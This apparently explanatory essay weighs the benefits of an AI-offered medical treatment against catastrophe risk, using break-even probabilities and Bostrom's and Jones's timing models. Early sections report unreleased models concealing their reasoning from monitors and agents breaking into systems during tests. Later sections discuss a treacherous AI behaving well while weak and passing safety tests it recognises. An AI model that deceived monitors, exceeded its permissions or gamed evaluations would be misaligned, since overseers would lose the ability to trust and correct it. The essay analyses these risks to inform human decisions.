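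Some unreleased models concealed how they reached their answers, or produced misleading explanations that seemed designed to satisfy human monitors. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* adds that in some tests, people found the systems difficult or even impossible to control. One researcher said that if models become smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

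Daily Sabah reported that some of the sources thought the companies could fix the problem, while others wanted them to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe, and that it might hold models back even if that hurt the company.

If the report is right, the treatment case becomes harder. Doctors might ask the AI why it chose one compound over another and get a convincing explanation that had little to do with the real reason. That would be worse than no explanation, because it might persuade them to skip a test.

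The report is weaker evidence than the investigations of the July attacks. The employees are unnamed, and the published accounts leave out how often the models concealed their reasoning and in which tests. Alarmed employees may also be more willing to talk to a journalist. But these employees can see systems that outsiders can't, and neither company, in its reported reply, denied what they described.

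### Why no published probability fits the offer

Published warnings about AI do not supply an agreed probability of catastrophe to apply to the treatment. NDTV reported in September 2026 that a researcher at Anthropic had put the odds of human extinction above 10%, but other warnings in the same article contain no probability. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that AI "could kill all humans". Anthropic's Dario Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet, which is a claim about capability rather than likelihood. Many people disagree with these warnings. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, dismissed calls for a pause, and President Trump called the alarm a hoax.

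The 10% figure is one person's judgement about the risk of extinction, and as reported it has no end date. Someone deciding about the treatment needs to estimate a much narrower risk, namely that accepting this offer on these terms would lead to a disaster that refusing it would prevent.

An estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction covers every system that anyone might build, so it would usually be far too high as an estimate of the risk from accepting a single offer of help. If each accepted offer carried a 10% chance of extinction, and the risks were independent, accepting 50 offers would make extinction 99.5% likely. But an extinction estimate leaves out disasters that people would survive, including a permanent loss of control.

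Some of the danger would remain even if people refused the treatment. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of extinction is 10% if they accept it and 9.9% if they refuse, because other companies will continue building similar systems either way. Accepting would then add a tenth of a percentage point. Nobody has published an estimate of that difference for an offer like this one, and it would depend on the terms. For example, an AI that ran the factory would pose a different risk from one that supplied a recipe and was then switched off.

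The July incidents don't provide the number either. Anthropic found break-ins in about one of every 23,500 runs it reviewed, whereas AISI found unsanctioned actions in about one in 12. AISI counted failed attempts as well as successful ones, and it deliberately gave its agents internet access. Nine of AISI's 10 problem runs came from Mythos 5, in 43 attempts, and the other came from GPT-5.6 Sol, in 35. Neither rate measures how often such behaviour would end in catastrophe, and none of these runs involved an offer of medical help.

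### An AI that obeys the wrong people

An AI could also be dangerous because it does exactly what its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that making an AI more obedient may reduce the risk that it takes over while increasing the risk that people misuse it. They are concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI better than people at virtually all intellectual work. An AGI powerful enough to dominate humanity for itself would also be powerful enough to do so for whoever commanded it. A would-be dictator couldn't rely on a misaligned AI to carry out a long plan, but could rely on an aligned one.

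In the treatment case, the AI might serve the company that owns it. The company could tell the AI to design a drug that patients must take every month and that nobody else can make, then threaten to cut off supplies to any country that tried to regulate the company. The treatment would work and the AI would be under its owner's control, but the public would have lost control of something it cared about. A user with worse intentions might want to use the AI's knowledge of biology to make a weapon.

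Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call this a trade-off because people may be able to reduce one risk without increasing the other by the same amount. Much depends on whose goals the AI serves. If it gave weight to everyone whose interests matter morally, its operators would have no excluded group to exploit. Alignment also comes in degrees, so an AI might be aligned enough not to seize power itself but not reliable enough for someone else to seize power with it. A partly aligned AI might also be obedient enough to help with one terrible act and still be capable of turning on everyone later.

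They think many current alignment methods probably make misuse easier in practice. Training models to be helpful and follow instructions also makes them more useful to people with harmful aims. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests too, but users keep finding ways around this, and anyone able to retrain a model can remove the refusals cheaply. The paper doesn't quantify the added risk, and its evidence comes from language models much weaker than the AGI it discusses. Some of that evidence is reassuring. Two early studies of biological attacks found that people with a language model did not produce significantly more viable plans than people with only the internet. However, the paper also cites later company assessments that found models more useful.

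Checking the AI's goals would therefore not be enough to make the treatment safe to accept. People would also need to know who could give the AI orders, and whether anyone could stop those people from abusing that power.

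## How to weigh benefit against risk

In the treatment case, refusing the AI's help could lead to 200,000 deaths, while accepting it carries some chance of a disaster that would kill far more people. One way to compare the two options is to find the break-even probability, which is the probability of disaster at which accepting and refusing would be equally good.

Let B be the benefit of accepting if all goes well and L the loss if it ends in disaster, both compared with what would have happened if people had refused. If the chance of disaster is p, people have a chance of 1 − p of gaining B and a chance of p of losing L. On average, accepting does more good than harm when

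*(1 − p) × B > p × L*

Adding p × B to both sides gives B > p × (B + L). People should therefore accept only when

*p < B / (B + L)*

### The treatment case, worked twice

Suppose first that the disaster would be human extinction. B is 200,000 lives and L is about 8 billion, counting only people alive today. The break-even probability is 200,000 divided by 8,000,200,000, or about 1 in 40,000.

Now suppose people test the drug in trials the AI has no part in, start with a limited number of patients, and can withdraw the drug if something goes wrong. If these precautions cap the loss at 1 million lives, the break-even probability is 200,000 divided by 1,200,000, or 1 in 6. Even if the precautions also delayed the treatment by six months, reducing B to 150,000 lives, the break-even probability would be about 1 in 8.

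Limiting the loss can matter more than estimating the probability of disaster. Suppose experts' estimates of that probability range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. People should refuse the help at any estimate in that range if the disaster would be extinction, but accept it at any of them if the loss is capped at 1 million lives, so research that narrowed the range would not change either decision.

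Precautions that limit the damage from a disaster can fail, and even a small chance of complete failure can change whether people should accept the AI's help. Suppose the help is expected to save 190,000 lives, but carries a 5% chance of a disaster that kills 1 million people and a further 1 in 100,000 chance that the precautions fail completely and all 8 billion people die. The expected loss is 50,000 lives from the smaller disaster and 80,000 from extinction, so people should accept the help. If the chance of complete failure is 1 in 50,000 instead, the total expected loss rises to 210,000 lives and they should refuse.

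### The chance that accepting causes the disaster

In the formula, p is the chance that accepting this offer causes the disaster. The chance that the AI is misaligned may be much higher, because a misaligned AI could still supply a sound treatment, perhaps while waiting for a better opportunity to do harm. Suppose there is a 1 in 5 chance that the AI is misaligned, a 1 in 10 chance that a misaligned AI would use this offer to cause a disaster, and a 1 in 100 chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it. Multiplying these gives a p of 1 in 5,000, which is eight times too high if the disaster would be extinction, but far below 1 in 6.

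When estimating the risk of accepting help, people would also have to count the chance that a well-meaning AI makes a disastrous mistake or that its owner misuses it. They would have to leave out any danger that would exist even if they refused.

A published estimate of the danger from AI as a whole is no substitute for p. If people used Yoshua Bengio's 2023 figure of 20% as p, quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), they would refuse the treatment even with the loss capped.

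### How much risk faster growth would justify

Overall estimates are more relevant to deciding whether to develop advanced AI at all. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) works out how much extinction risk people should accept in return for the economic growth AI might bring.

Jones, an economist at Stanford, assumes that AI raises growth in consumption per person to 10% a year. This is deliberately optimistic, since the American figure has been about 2% for the past 150 years. In his simpler model, each year of using the AI also carries a fixed chance of killing everyone, and people choose how long to use it. They should stop once the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six years of average consumption.

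If the yearly risk is 1%, the growth rate divided by the risk is 10. People should therefore keep using the AI until they are rich enough for a year of life to be worth ten years of consumption instead of six. How long that takes depends on the utility function, which describes how much wellbeing people get from what they consume:

*u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)*

Here c is consumption, ū is a constant that makes being alive better than being dead, and γ (gamma) measures the curvature, or how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When γ is 1, the formula becomes ū + log c, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. When γ is 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, so wellbeing can never rise above ū. On the scale Jones uses, an average American's wellbeing is then 6 and ū is 7, so even infinite consumption would raise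 wellbeing by only a sixth.

How long people should use the AI depends heavily on the curvature, γ. If the yearly risk of extinction is 1% and γ is 1, they should use it for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and running a 33% total risk of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. But if the yearly risk is 2%, they should not use the AI at all with either value of γ. Jones made up both yearly risks for illustration, and he says the range of uncertainty surely includes both.

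His second model replaces the yearly risk with a single chance that everyone dies when people adopt the AI. It also allows for the possibility that AI halves the death rate from 1% a year to 0.5%, which would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the highest risk of extinction people should accept in each case, including an extreme one in which AI immediately makes consumption infinite.

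| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, longer lives raise the cut-off much more than infinite consumption does. Extra consumption is worth less as people get richer, but extra years of life don't lose value in the same way. Extinction also takes away years of life, so people can directly weigh the years they might gain against the years they might lose. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year, so doubling life expectancy makes a life worth about a third more. That would justify an extinction risk of up to 25%, even with no extra growth.

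The treatment in our example would save far fewer lives than the AI in Jones's model. At a death rate of 1%, 80 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. The AI would prevent half of those deaths, or 40 million, every year, whereas the treatment would prevent 100,000 a year for two years. That is why a 25% risk could be acceptable in his model, while a risk of 1 in 40,000 is already too high for the treatment.

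The results also depend on how much weight people give to the future. With infinite consumption and γ at 2, discounting the future less lowers the cut-off from 7.1% to 3.1% if lives stay the same length, because people have more future to lose. If lives get longer, the same change raises the cut-off from 30.4% to 91.2%, partly because Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths mean a growing population. In a separate example with a fixed number of births and no discounting, he finds that doubling life expectancy would justify a risk of up to 50%.

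A government could not adopt these cut-offs as safety limits. Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and he acknowledges that many people would disagree. If extinction is worse, the cut-offs should be lower. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which uses the same type of utility function, adds that people's attitude to spreading consumption over time may be a poor guide to how much extinction risk humanity should accept. It also warns that the decision to deploy AI may fall to a few people who are unusually willing to take risks.

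### Paying to reduce the risk

People can also spend money to make AI safer. In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that someone will develop advanced AI and asks how much the added safety is worth.

The United States gave up about 4% of its economic output to deal with Covid-19, which had a death rate of roughly 0.3%. American officials value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual output per person.

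Safety spending may not work, however. In Jones's main example, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over the next decade, and at most half of that risk is avoidable. Spending an entire year's output would remove half of the avoidable part. On those assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, and the best amount averaged 8.1% of output. In a third of them it was zero, generally because the risk was tiny or the spending did little to reduce it. None of these figures includes the welfare of future generations.

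In the treatment case, extra safety would take time as well as money, and six more months of checks would lead to 50,000 deaths. If a disaster would mean extinction, the checks would be worth it as long as they reduced p by more than about 1 in 160,000. If the loss were capped at 1 million lives, the checks would have to reduce p by about four percentage points.

### Waiting until deployment is safer

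Delay can also be dangerous because people may face other threats that an advanced AI could help them survive. Suppose a superintelligent AI would protect humanity from every other danger if it were aligned and cause extinction if it were not. People want to deploy it at the time that gives humanity the best chance of surviving.

Each year that people delay advanced AI, safety research makes the AI more likely to be aligned, but a nuclear war or another catastrophe might cause extinction first. They should keep waiting as long as the yearly proportional rise in the chance that the AI is aligned is greater than the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) credits this condition to Binder (2021) and Bostrom (2026).

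Suppose safety research removes a tenth of the remaining deployment risk each year, and the risk of extinction from other causes is 0.1% a year. If the deployment risk is 10%, waiting another year lowers it by one percentage point but adds about 0.1 points of risk from other causes, so people should wait. They should deploy when the deployment risk has fallen to 1%, because another year of research would then lower it by only 0.1 points, which is about equal to the risk added by waiting.

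A government that expects a nuclear war would destroy it might deploy sooner. If it puts its own risk of destruction at 1% a year, the same calculation would lead it to deploy at a risk of about 9%, even though the rest of humanity would be better off waiting.

The model includes only survival, so it gives no weight to the patients an AI might cure in the meantime or to disasters short of extinction. It also depends on continued progress in safety research. If progress stopped while the deployment risk was still 10%, waiting would only add danger from other causes.

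### When nobody knows the probability

The main objection to all these calculations is that nobody knows p. In the treatment case, a small error in either p or L can reverse the answer:

| Loss if disaster strikes | Chance of disaster | Expected lives saved by accepting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1 in 50,000 | 40,000 | Accept |
| 8 billion | 1 in 30,000 | −67,000 | Refuse |
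| 1 million | 15% | 20,000 | Accept |
| 1 million | 18% | −16,000 | Refuse |
| 1.2 million | 15% | −10,000 | Refuse |

Asking an AI to estimate the risk would not settle the matter. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered a survey question about the danger. The 10% figure is for AI in general, and it may be strongly influenced by the human estimates in the text the models learned from.

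People may be able to decide without knowing p exactly. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, discusses cases in which people can list the possible outcomes but can't say how likely each one is. He gives the example of a regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. Regulators should go ahead, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. But if the costs and benefits could each be anything from nothing to $900 billion, this comparison doesn't help.

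The equivalent in the treatment case is to find the highest value of p that people can't rule out, and check whether it is below the break-even probability. This is much easier when the loss is capped. People would need to have accepted about 17 similar offers without a disaster to be 95% confident that p was below 1 in 6, and about 120,000 to be equally confident that it was below 1 in 40,000. Even then, they would have to assume that the AI would treat the next offer like the earlier ones, which an AI waiting for the right moment to betray them would not do.

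Gan uses a similar approach for a regulator who wants to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe from an AI company without delaying development by more than a year. The regulator doesn't know how much protection each month of safety research provides, but in Gan's model it needs only a minimum that it can rely on. If research provides just enough protection for his proposed policy to work, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% at full speed to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI services over five years. This result depends on the regulator being right about the minimum, which nobody has measured. Gan takes his starting figures from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. An 8% chance of permanently losing control would also be far too great a risk to take for the treatment alone.

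### Choosing without a reliable estimate

People have to decide even when nobody can give a reliable range for p. They could choose the option with the best expected value, choose the one with the least bad worst case, or follow the precautionary principle.

To use expected value, people have to put a number on p. One traditional method treats every possibility as equally likely, but Sunstein calls this arbitrary. In the treatment case, it would make disaster as likely as success simply because there are two possibilities.

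Averaging experts' estimates is more reasonable, but the result can depend almost entirely on the pessimists. Suppose one expert puts the chance of extinction from accepting the treatment at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in a million. Anyone who gave the pessimist's estimate more than about 2.4% of the weight should refuse. Nobody could show that the right weight was 2% rather than 3%, so the calculation would look much more exact than it was.

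Worst-case reasoning, or maximin, does not require a probability. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes it as considering only the worst outcome that each action may produce. In the treatment case, the worst result of accepting is extinction and the worst result of refusing is 200,000 deaths, so under maximin people should refuse. They would still have to refuse if the chance of extinction were one in a trillion, or if the treatment would save 100 million people. The rule's main fault is that it ignores the size of the benefit and the likelihood of the disaster. It also gives no answer if refusing could lead to extinction too, for example because people needed the AI's help to stop a pandemic.

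The philosopher John Rawls, whose work Sunstein discusses, thought worst-case reasoning made most sense when people can't estimate the probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and the risky option could lead to something they can hardly accept. The treatment case may meet the first and third conditions, but the second would require people to care little about 200,000 lives. A company that wanted an unverified AI to write slightly better advertisements would come much closer to meeting all three.

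A variation called minimax regret does account for the lost benefit. People work out how much they would regret each choice if it turned out to be wrong, then choose the one with the smaller maximum regret. Refusing a sound treatment would mean regretting 200,000 deaths, and accepting a disastrous one would mean regretting up to 8 billion, so under this rule they should refuse. If the treatment would save 2 million people and the disaster could kill at most 1 million, they should accept, whereas worst-case reasoning would still lead them to refuse. But minimax regret, like worst-case reasoning, doesn't account for how likely the disaster is. If the treatment would save 200,000 people and the disaster could kill at most 1 million, the rule would lead them to refuse even if the chance of disaster were one in a million.

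The precautionary principle is harder to apply because people use the name for several different rules. One argument for it, quoted in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026), is that when people understand the consequences of only one option, and most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of the known risks will make the other option look better than it is. This fits the treatment case well, because people know roughly what happens if they refuse, but an AI might cause harm in a way nobody has imagined.

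If any conceivable disaster justified refusal, however, people could never accept anything. Sunstein explains that the philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore applies the principle only to credible threats. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026), a paper about whether AI systems can suffer, identifies a difficulty with this kind of limit that also applies here. People need to set a probability at which precautions begin, and they may not know whether the risk is above or below it.

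A fixed threshold can also lead to the wrong decision when people know the probabilities. Suppose a government takes precautions only when the chance of disaster is at least 1%. It would accept a treatment with a 0.1% chance of causing extinction, although the expected loss is 8 million lives, but would refuse a treatment with a 5% chance of killing 1 million people, although accepting it would save an expected 140,000 lives.

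If a disaster could mean extinction, the choice between these rules may matter less than it seems, because even people who use expected value should refuse the treatment unless they are nearly certain that the pessimists are wrong. The rules lead to different choices when the loss is capped. If there is good evidence that p is well below 1 in 6, expected value is then the better guide, because following worst-case reasoning or minimax regret would mean letting 200,000 people die to avoid a smaller expected loss.

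## Whether to wait, and whose interests count

People who refuse an AI's help today can still accept it later. In the treatment case, they might study the AI for a year before deciding. About 100,000 patients would die during that year, so the wait would be worthwhile only if it made accepting the treatment safer by enough to justify those deaths. Waiting more than two years would be pointless, because human researchers would have their own treatment by then.

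Humanity faces a similar choice about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculates how long people should wait before launching it. He generally arrives at delays of less than ten years, unless the risk is very high and safety research is slow. The delays are short largely because he counts only the interests of people alive today.

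### The comparison with risky surgery

Some writers compare building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks the comparison is misleading because people aren't safe if they don't build superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and superintelligence might be able to prevent most of those deaths.

He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient might live for several more months, with a small but growing risk of dying each day. Surgery carries a much higher risk of immediate death, but success would bring many more years in better health. The patient could also wait for a more skilful surgeon, but might die before one arrived.

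But a patient who chooses surgery risks only their own life, whereas whoever launched a superintelligence would risk everyone's, including the lives of people who would have refused.

### Where the 97% ceiling comes from

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live without it and would have 1,400 years with it, unless the launch killed everyone at once. If the chance of that is x, launching increases average life expectancy when

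*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

This is true as long as x is below about 97%.

The 40 years is roughly the difference between global life expectancy, 73, and the median age, which is a little over 30. The 1,400 years comes from the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. If that rate never rose with age, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

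The ceiling therefore depends on superintelligence curing ageing for everyone who survives the launch. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the ceiling would fall to 33%. The model also gives the 1,400th year of life the same weight as the coming year, and it allows for only two outcomes, a long life or sudden death. One reader objected in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people might survive in permanent servitude, perhaps to whoever controlled the AI.

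On Bostrom's assumptions, launching at a 97% risk would raise average life expectancy by about two years, but everyone would almost certainly die at once. Bostrom has said that it would be highly misleading to call such a risk acceptable based on this model, which shows only when launching raises life expectancy. In the paper, he observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them.

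### How long to wait for safer AI

Bostrom's later models let people wait while safety research reduces the risk. The table gives his results for research that removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. The columns show the chance that launching today would kill everyone.

| Assumptions about the value of life | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
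| Future years discounted by 3% a year | Launch now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 17.4 years |
| Discounted, with life twice as good after launch | Launch now | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | 12.8 years |
| As above, but extra years matter less in a longer life | Launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 14.1 years |

When every year counts equally, people should stop waiting once the risk has fallen to about 19%, however high it was at the start. At that point, another year of research would lower the risk by about two percentage points. But about 2.5% of people would die during that year, and each of them would have had an 81% chance of surviving a launch. Waiting another year would therefore leave people's overall chance of a long life about the same.

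Discounting the future makes people wait longer because most of the benefit from a successful launch lies centuries away, whereas people killed by a failed launch would lose the years just ahead of them. If life would be much better after the launch, people have more reason to hurry, but only up to a point, because they have to survive the launch to benefit.

How long to wait also depends on how fast safety research reduces the risk. If research halves the remaining risk every year, people facing a 50% risk should wait only 3.9 years, because most of the risk is soon gone. If research doesn't reduce the risk at all, they have no reason to wait and must choose between launching now and never launching.

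Whether to wait can depend entirely on the discount rate. In Bostrom's model, with no safety progress and a 50% risk, the best choice is to launch immediately if every year counts equally, and never to launch if people discount the future by 3% a year. Without discounting, an immediate launch is best even at a 95% risk. People who agree on every fact about AI could still disagree about the discount rate, so a government could not settle that disagreement by learning more about AI.

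### Moving quickly, then pausing

Bostrom's advice, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is that developers should move quickly towards being able to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), then be ready to pause before they deploy it fully.

He expects safety research to go faster once the system exists. Researchers could run it in a closed environment, look for faults and perhaps use it in the research, instead of guessing from weaker systems. They would probably make the easiest discoveries early, and progress would then slow.

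In one of his scenarios, the system already exists. Research reduces the risk at a rate of 70% a year for nearly four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years and 2% a year after that. The best pause ends at one of the points where the rate drops, after nearly four months if the initial risk is 5%, after 1.3 years if it is 20% or 50%, and after 6.3 years if it is 80% or more.

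If the system is still years away, under this model it can be better to build it sooner. Suppose AGI would normally arrive in five years, and research before then reduces the risk by only 5% a year. If the initial risk is 50%, the best plan is to obtain the system immediately, pause for 1.3 years and then launch it, 3.7 years ahead of schedule.

Bostrom assumes these rates of progress, and nobody has measured how much faster safety research would go with the finished system. His model also places all the danger from the AI at the moment of launch. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them, so a system can do harm before anyone deploys it. If a superintelligence could escape during the pause, people would have less reason to hurry to build it.

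### Pauses that make things worse

A badly designed pause could leave people worse off than no pause. If it came too early, people might decide it was pointless and refuse a later one. Developers could move to countries with weaker rules, or a government could exempt national security, which would push the work into military programmes. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI might advance explosively afterwards. A worldwide ban might need oppressive enforcement, and a temporary ban might become permanent.

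Bostrom thinks a pause carries the fewest of these dangers when a company with a lead over its rivals uses some of that lead for extra safety work. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. Anthropic waits 14 days before letting new models help with AI research, which is a small step of this kind. But Bostrom estimates that any lead today is only a few months, shorter than many of the optimal pauses in his own models. Companies could pause longer if governments required all of them to, but government action would bring back many of the dangers on his list.

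He suggests that the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited period, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres were idle. He doesn't estimate how likely any of the failures are, and he says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own.

### Counting people who don't exist yet

Bostrom reached a very different conclusion in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. He considered the people who could live if humanity spread through the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. If each of its roughly 10 trillion stars could support 10 billion people, more than 10 trillion potential lives would be lost for every second of delay in settling them.

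Despite this apparently overwhelming argument for speed, Bostrom concluded that lowering existential risk (the risk of extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a thousand-year delay would use up only a tiny fraction of that time, whereas extinction would forfeit all of it. One percent of just one billion years is 10 million years.

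The two papers are consistent. The 2003 paper aims for the greatest total wellbeing across all people who could ever live. It also says that anyone who cares only about existing people would have to balance safety against speed, since those people might die before the benefits arrived. The 2026 paper works out that balance.

The two views lead to very different waits even when the risk is the same. Suppose launching today has a 50% chance of killing everyone, and research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. If only present people count, they should wait 9.4 years, and about a fifth of them would die during that time. If the aim is for humanity to survive, those deaths don't affect the calculation. With the same 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes as in the earlier example, people should wait about 38 years, until the risk from AI is just under 1%. By then, about three-fifths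 of the people alive at the start would have died.

Even someone who cares only about humanity's survival might accept some risk. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

Counting future people would also make a large difference to the treatment case. The break-even probability of 1 in 40,000 counted only people alive today. If extinction would also prevent a trillion future lives, the break-even probability would be about 1 in 5 million.

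### Caring about what happens after one's death

Jan Kulveit, commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, pointed out that people alive today care about how long they will live, but they also want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand.

Bostrom accepts that concern for children is a reason to wait longer, since the young have less to gain from hurrying. But people also love their parents, who may not have long to live, and he thinks the two concerns roughly cancel out. He also suggests that AI could help people understand the world by giving them better explanations. He does not answer the wish for the world to outlast oneself, which he says belongs in an analysis of existential risk that he left for later.

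Other commenters disagreed about how strong that wish is. One argued that it is weak, because birth rates are falling, governments spend little on the distant future, and survey participants did not find extinction uniquely bad. Another replied that countries plan decades ahead for climate change and centuries ahead for storing nuclear waste. People may care a great deal about future generations even if they care more about themselves.

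Even a modest concern for the future would change Bostrom's results. In the example with a 50% risk, people who wait 9.4 years have a life expectancy of about 910 years. If they gave up a tenth of that for future generations, they could wait nearly 20 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%.

### Killing most people to benefit a few

Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk in his model could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to a plan that certainly kills 97% of people and gives the other 3% very long lives. Almost everyone would find that plan monstrous. But it leaves survivors who could have children, so anyone who cares about future generations should think the gamble is even worse.

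Bostrom replied that deliberately killing people may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected results are the same. Choosing the victims by lottery would give everyone an equal chance, but it would still leave some people dead and others with centuries to live, and many people care about that inequality too.

These are reasons to think the mass killing is worse than the gamble. They don't show that the gamble is acceptable, and Bostrom doesn't claim that it is. The objection is strongest against anyone who uses the 97% figure to defend a launch, because they would have to explain why life expectancy should matter more than whether anyone survives.

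### Who would have to agree

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, accuses Bostrom of ignoring consent. He thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He doubts that most ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for the chance to live to 1,000. This is a guess, since he cites no survey, but Bostrom's calculations don't measure what people would agree to either.

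Häggström also accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey argument, in which someone promotes a bold claim and retreats to a more modest one when challenged. The bold claim is that humanity should hurry, and the modest one is that hurrying would be best if only existing people mattered. Häggström holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to first publish an analysis limited to existing people and leave future generations for later work.

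Bostrom has answered similar complaints from other people. He told Kulveit that a surgical patient makes the final decision but can still benefit from an analysis of the risks, and that people can study the consequences of a launch without first agreeing on who should decide. He also said that he would endorse the paper's focus on existing people only as one part of a more complex view. When Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper to support a strong claim and then retreat to a weaker one when challenged, Bostrom called this plausible.

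His replies are a fair defence of studying the question. But the paper opens by comparing superintelligence to risky surgery, without adding that the comparison holds only if future people don't count. A policymaker who read no further could easily miss how much depends on that assumption.

### Old and young

People of different ages would disagree about how long to wait even if they cared only about their own survival. By Bostrom's formula, if the initial risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year, someone who expects to live another ten years should want to wait only about four months, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait nearly 13 years.

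People who are ill, poor or unhappy also have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. Many ethical views give extra weight to helping those who are worst off, which Bostrom says would favour launching sooner. An opposing view holds that about 70 years is a full life and that dying before then is a much greater misfortune than dying later. That view favours waiting longer, because a failed launch would deprive the young of years that the old have already had.

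Bostrom rejects this view because, he argues, people value old age less only because it now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study suggests that many old people value the time they have left, but it doesn't show that they would want the young to run a high risk of dying for their sake.

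A treatment for ageing that didn't require superintelligence would reduce this conflict. In Bostrom's scenario where the system already exists and the risk is 50%, the best pause rises from 1.3 to 6.3 years if medicine has cut death rates to those of healthy young adults. People could therefore have reason to accept medical help from a limited AI even if they wanted to delay a more powerful one.

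### What a year of waiting must achieve

Waiting a year is worthwhile only if the reduction in risk outweighs what is lost during that year. The table applies this rule to Bostrom's simplest model and to the goal of human survival, again assuming a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes.

| Current risk from launching | Fall needed in a year if only present people count | Fall needed in a year for humanity's survival |
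|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 percentage points | 0.05 points |
| 20% | 1.9 points | 0.08 points |
| 5% | 2.3 points | about 0.1 points |
| 1% | 2.4 points (impossible) | about 0.1 points |

These changes are small, and people would need a way to tell whether they had happened. Bostrom also models safety tests that more dangerous AIs fail more often. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 years to three and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, good results allow people to launch two years earlier on average, at a slightly higher risk. Tests help in both cases because people can respond to the results instead of choosing a launch date in advance.

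But his tests usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. If an AI failed each test with a probability equal to its risk, people would need several thousand independent tests at each stage to detect a fall from 20% to 18%. An AI that recognised the tests and behaved better during them could also make the risk appear to fall when it hadn't. So before waiting, people should say what research they will do and which results would make them accept the help, keep waiting or refuse it.

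In the treatment case, a year's wait would need to lower the chance of extinction by about 1 in 80,000 to justify 100,000 deaths. If people had already capped the possible loss at 1 million lives, the wait would need to lower the chance of disaster by about eight percentage points. The figure is less than ten because a disaster would also prevent the treatment from saving lives. If the chance of disaster was already 8%, accepting at once would save an expected 104,000 lives, while waiting a year would save only 100,000 even if it removed all the risk.

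## The case for refusing outright

Supporters of strict refusal set no limit on how long people should wait before they can verify an AI's goals. Different writers have supplied different parts of the argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. An AI that is waiting for a chance to betray people will behave well while it is weak, just as a reliable one would.
2. People can't judge help that is beyond their understanding.
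3. If an AI powerful enough to kill everyone turns against people, they won't get a second attempt at controlling it.
4. Each time people accept an AI's help, they make the next offer harder to refuse.
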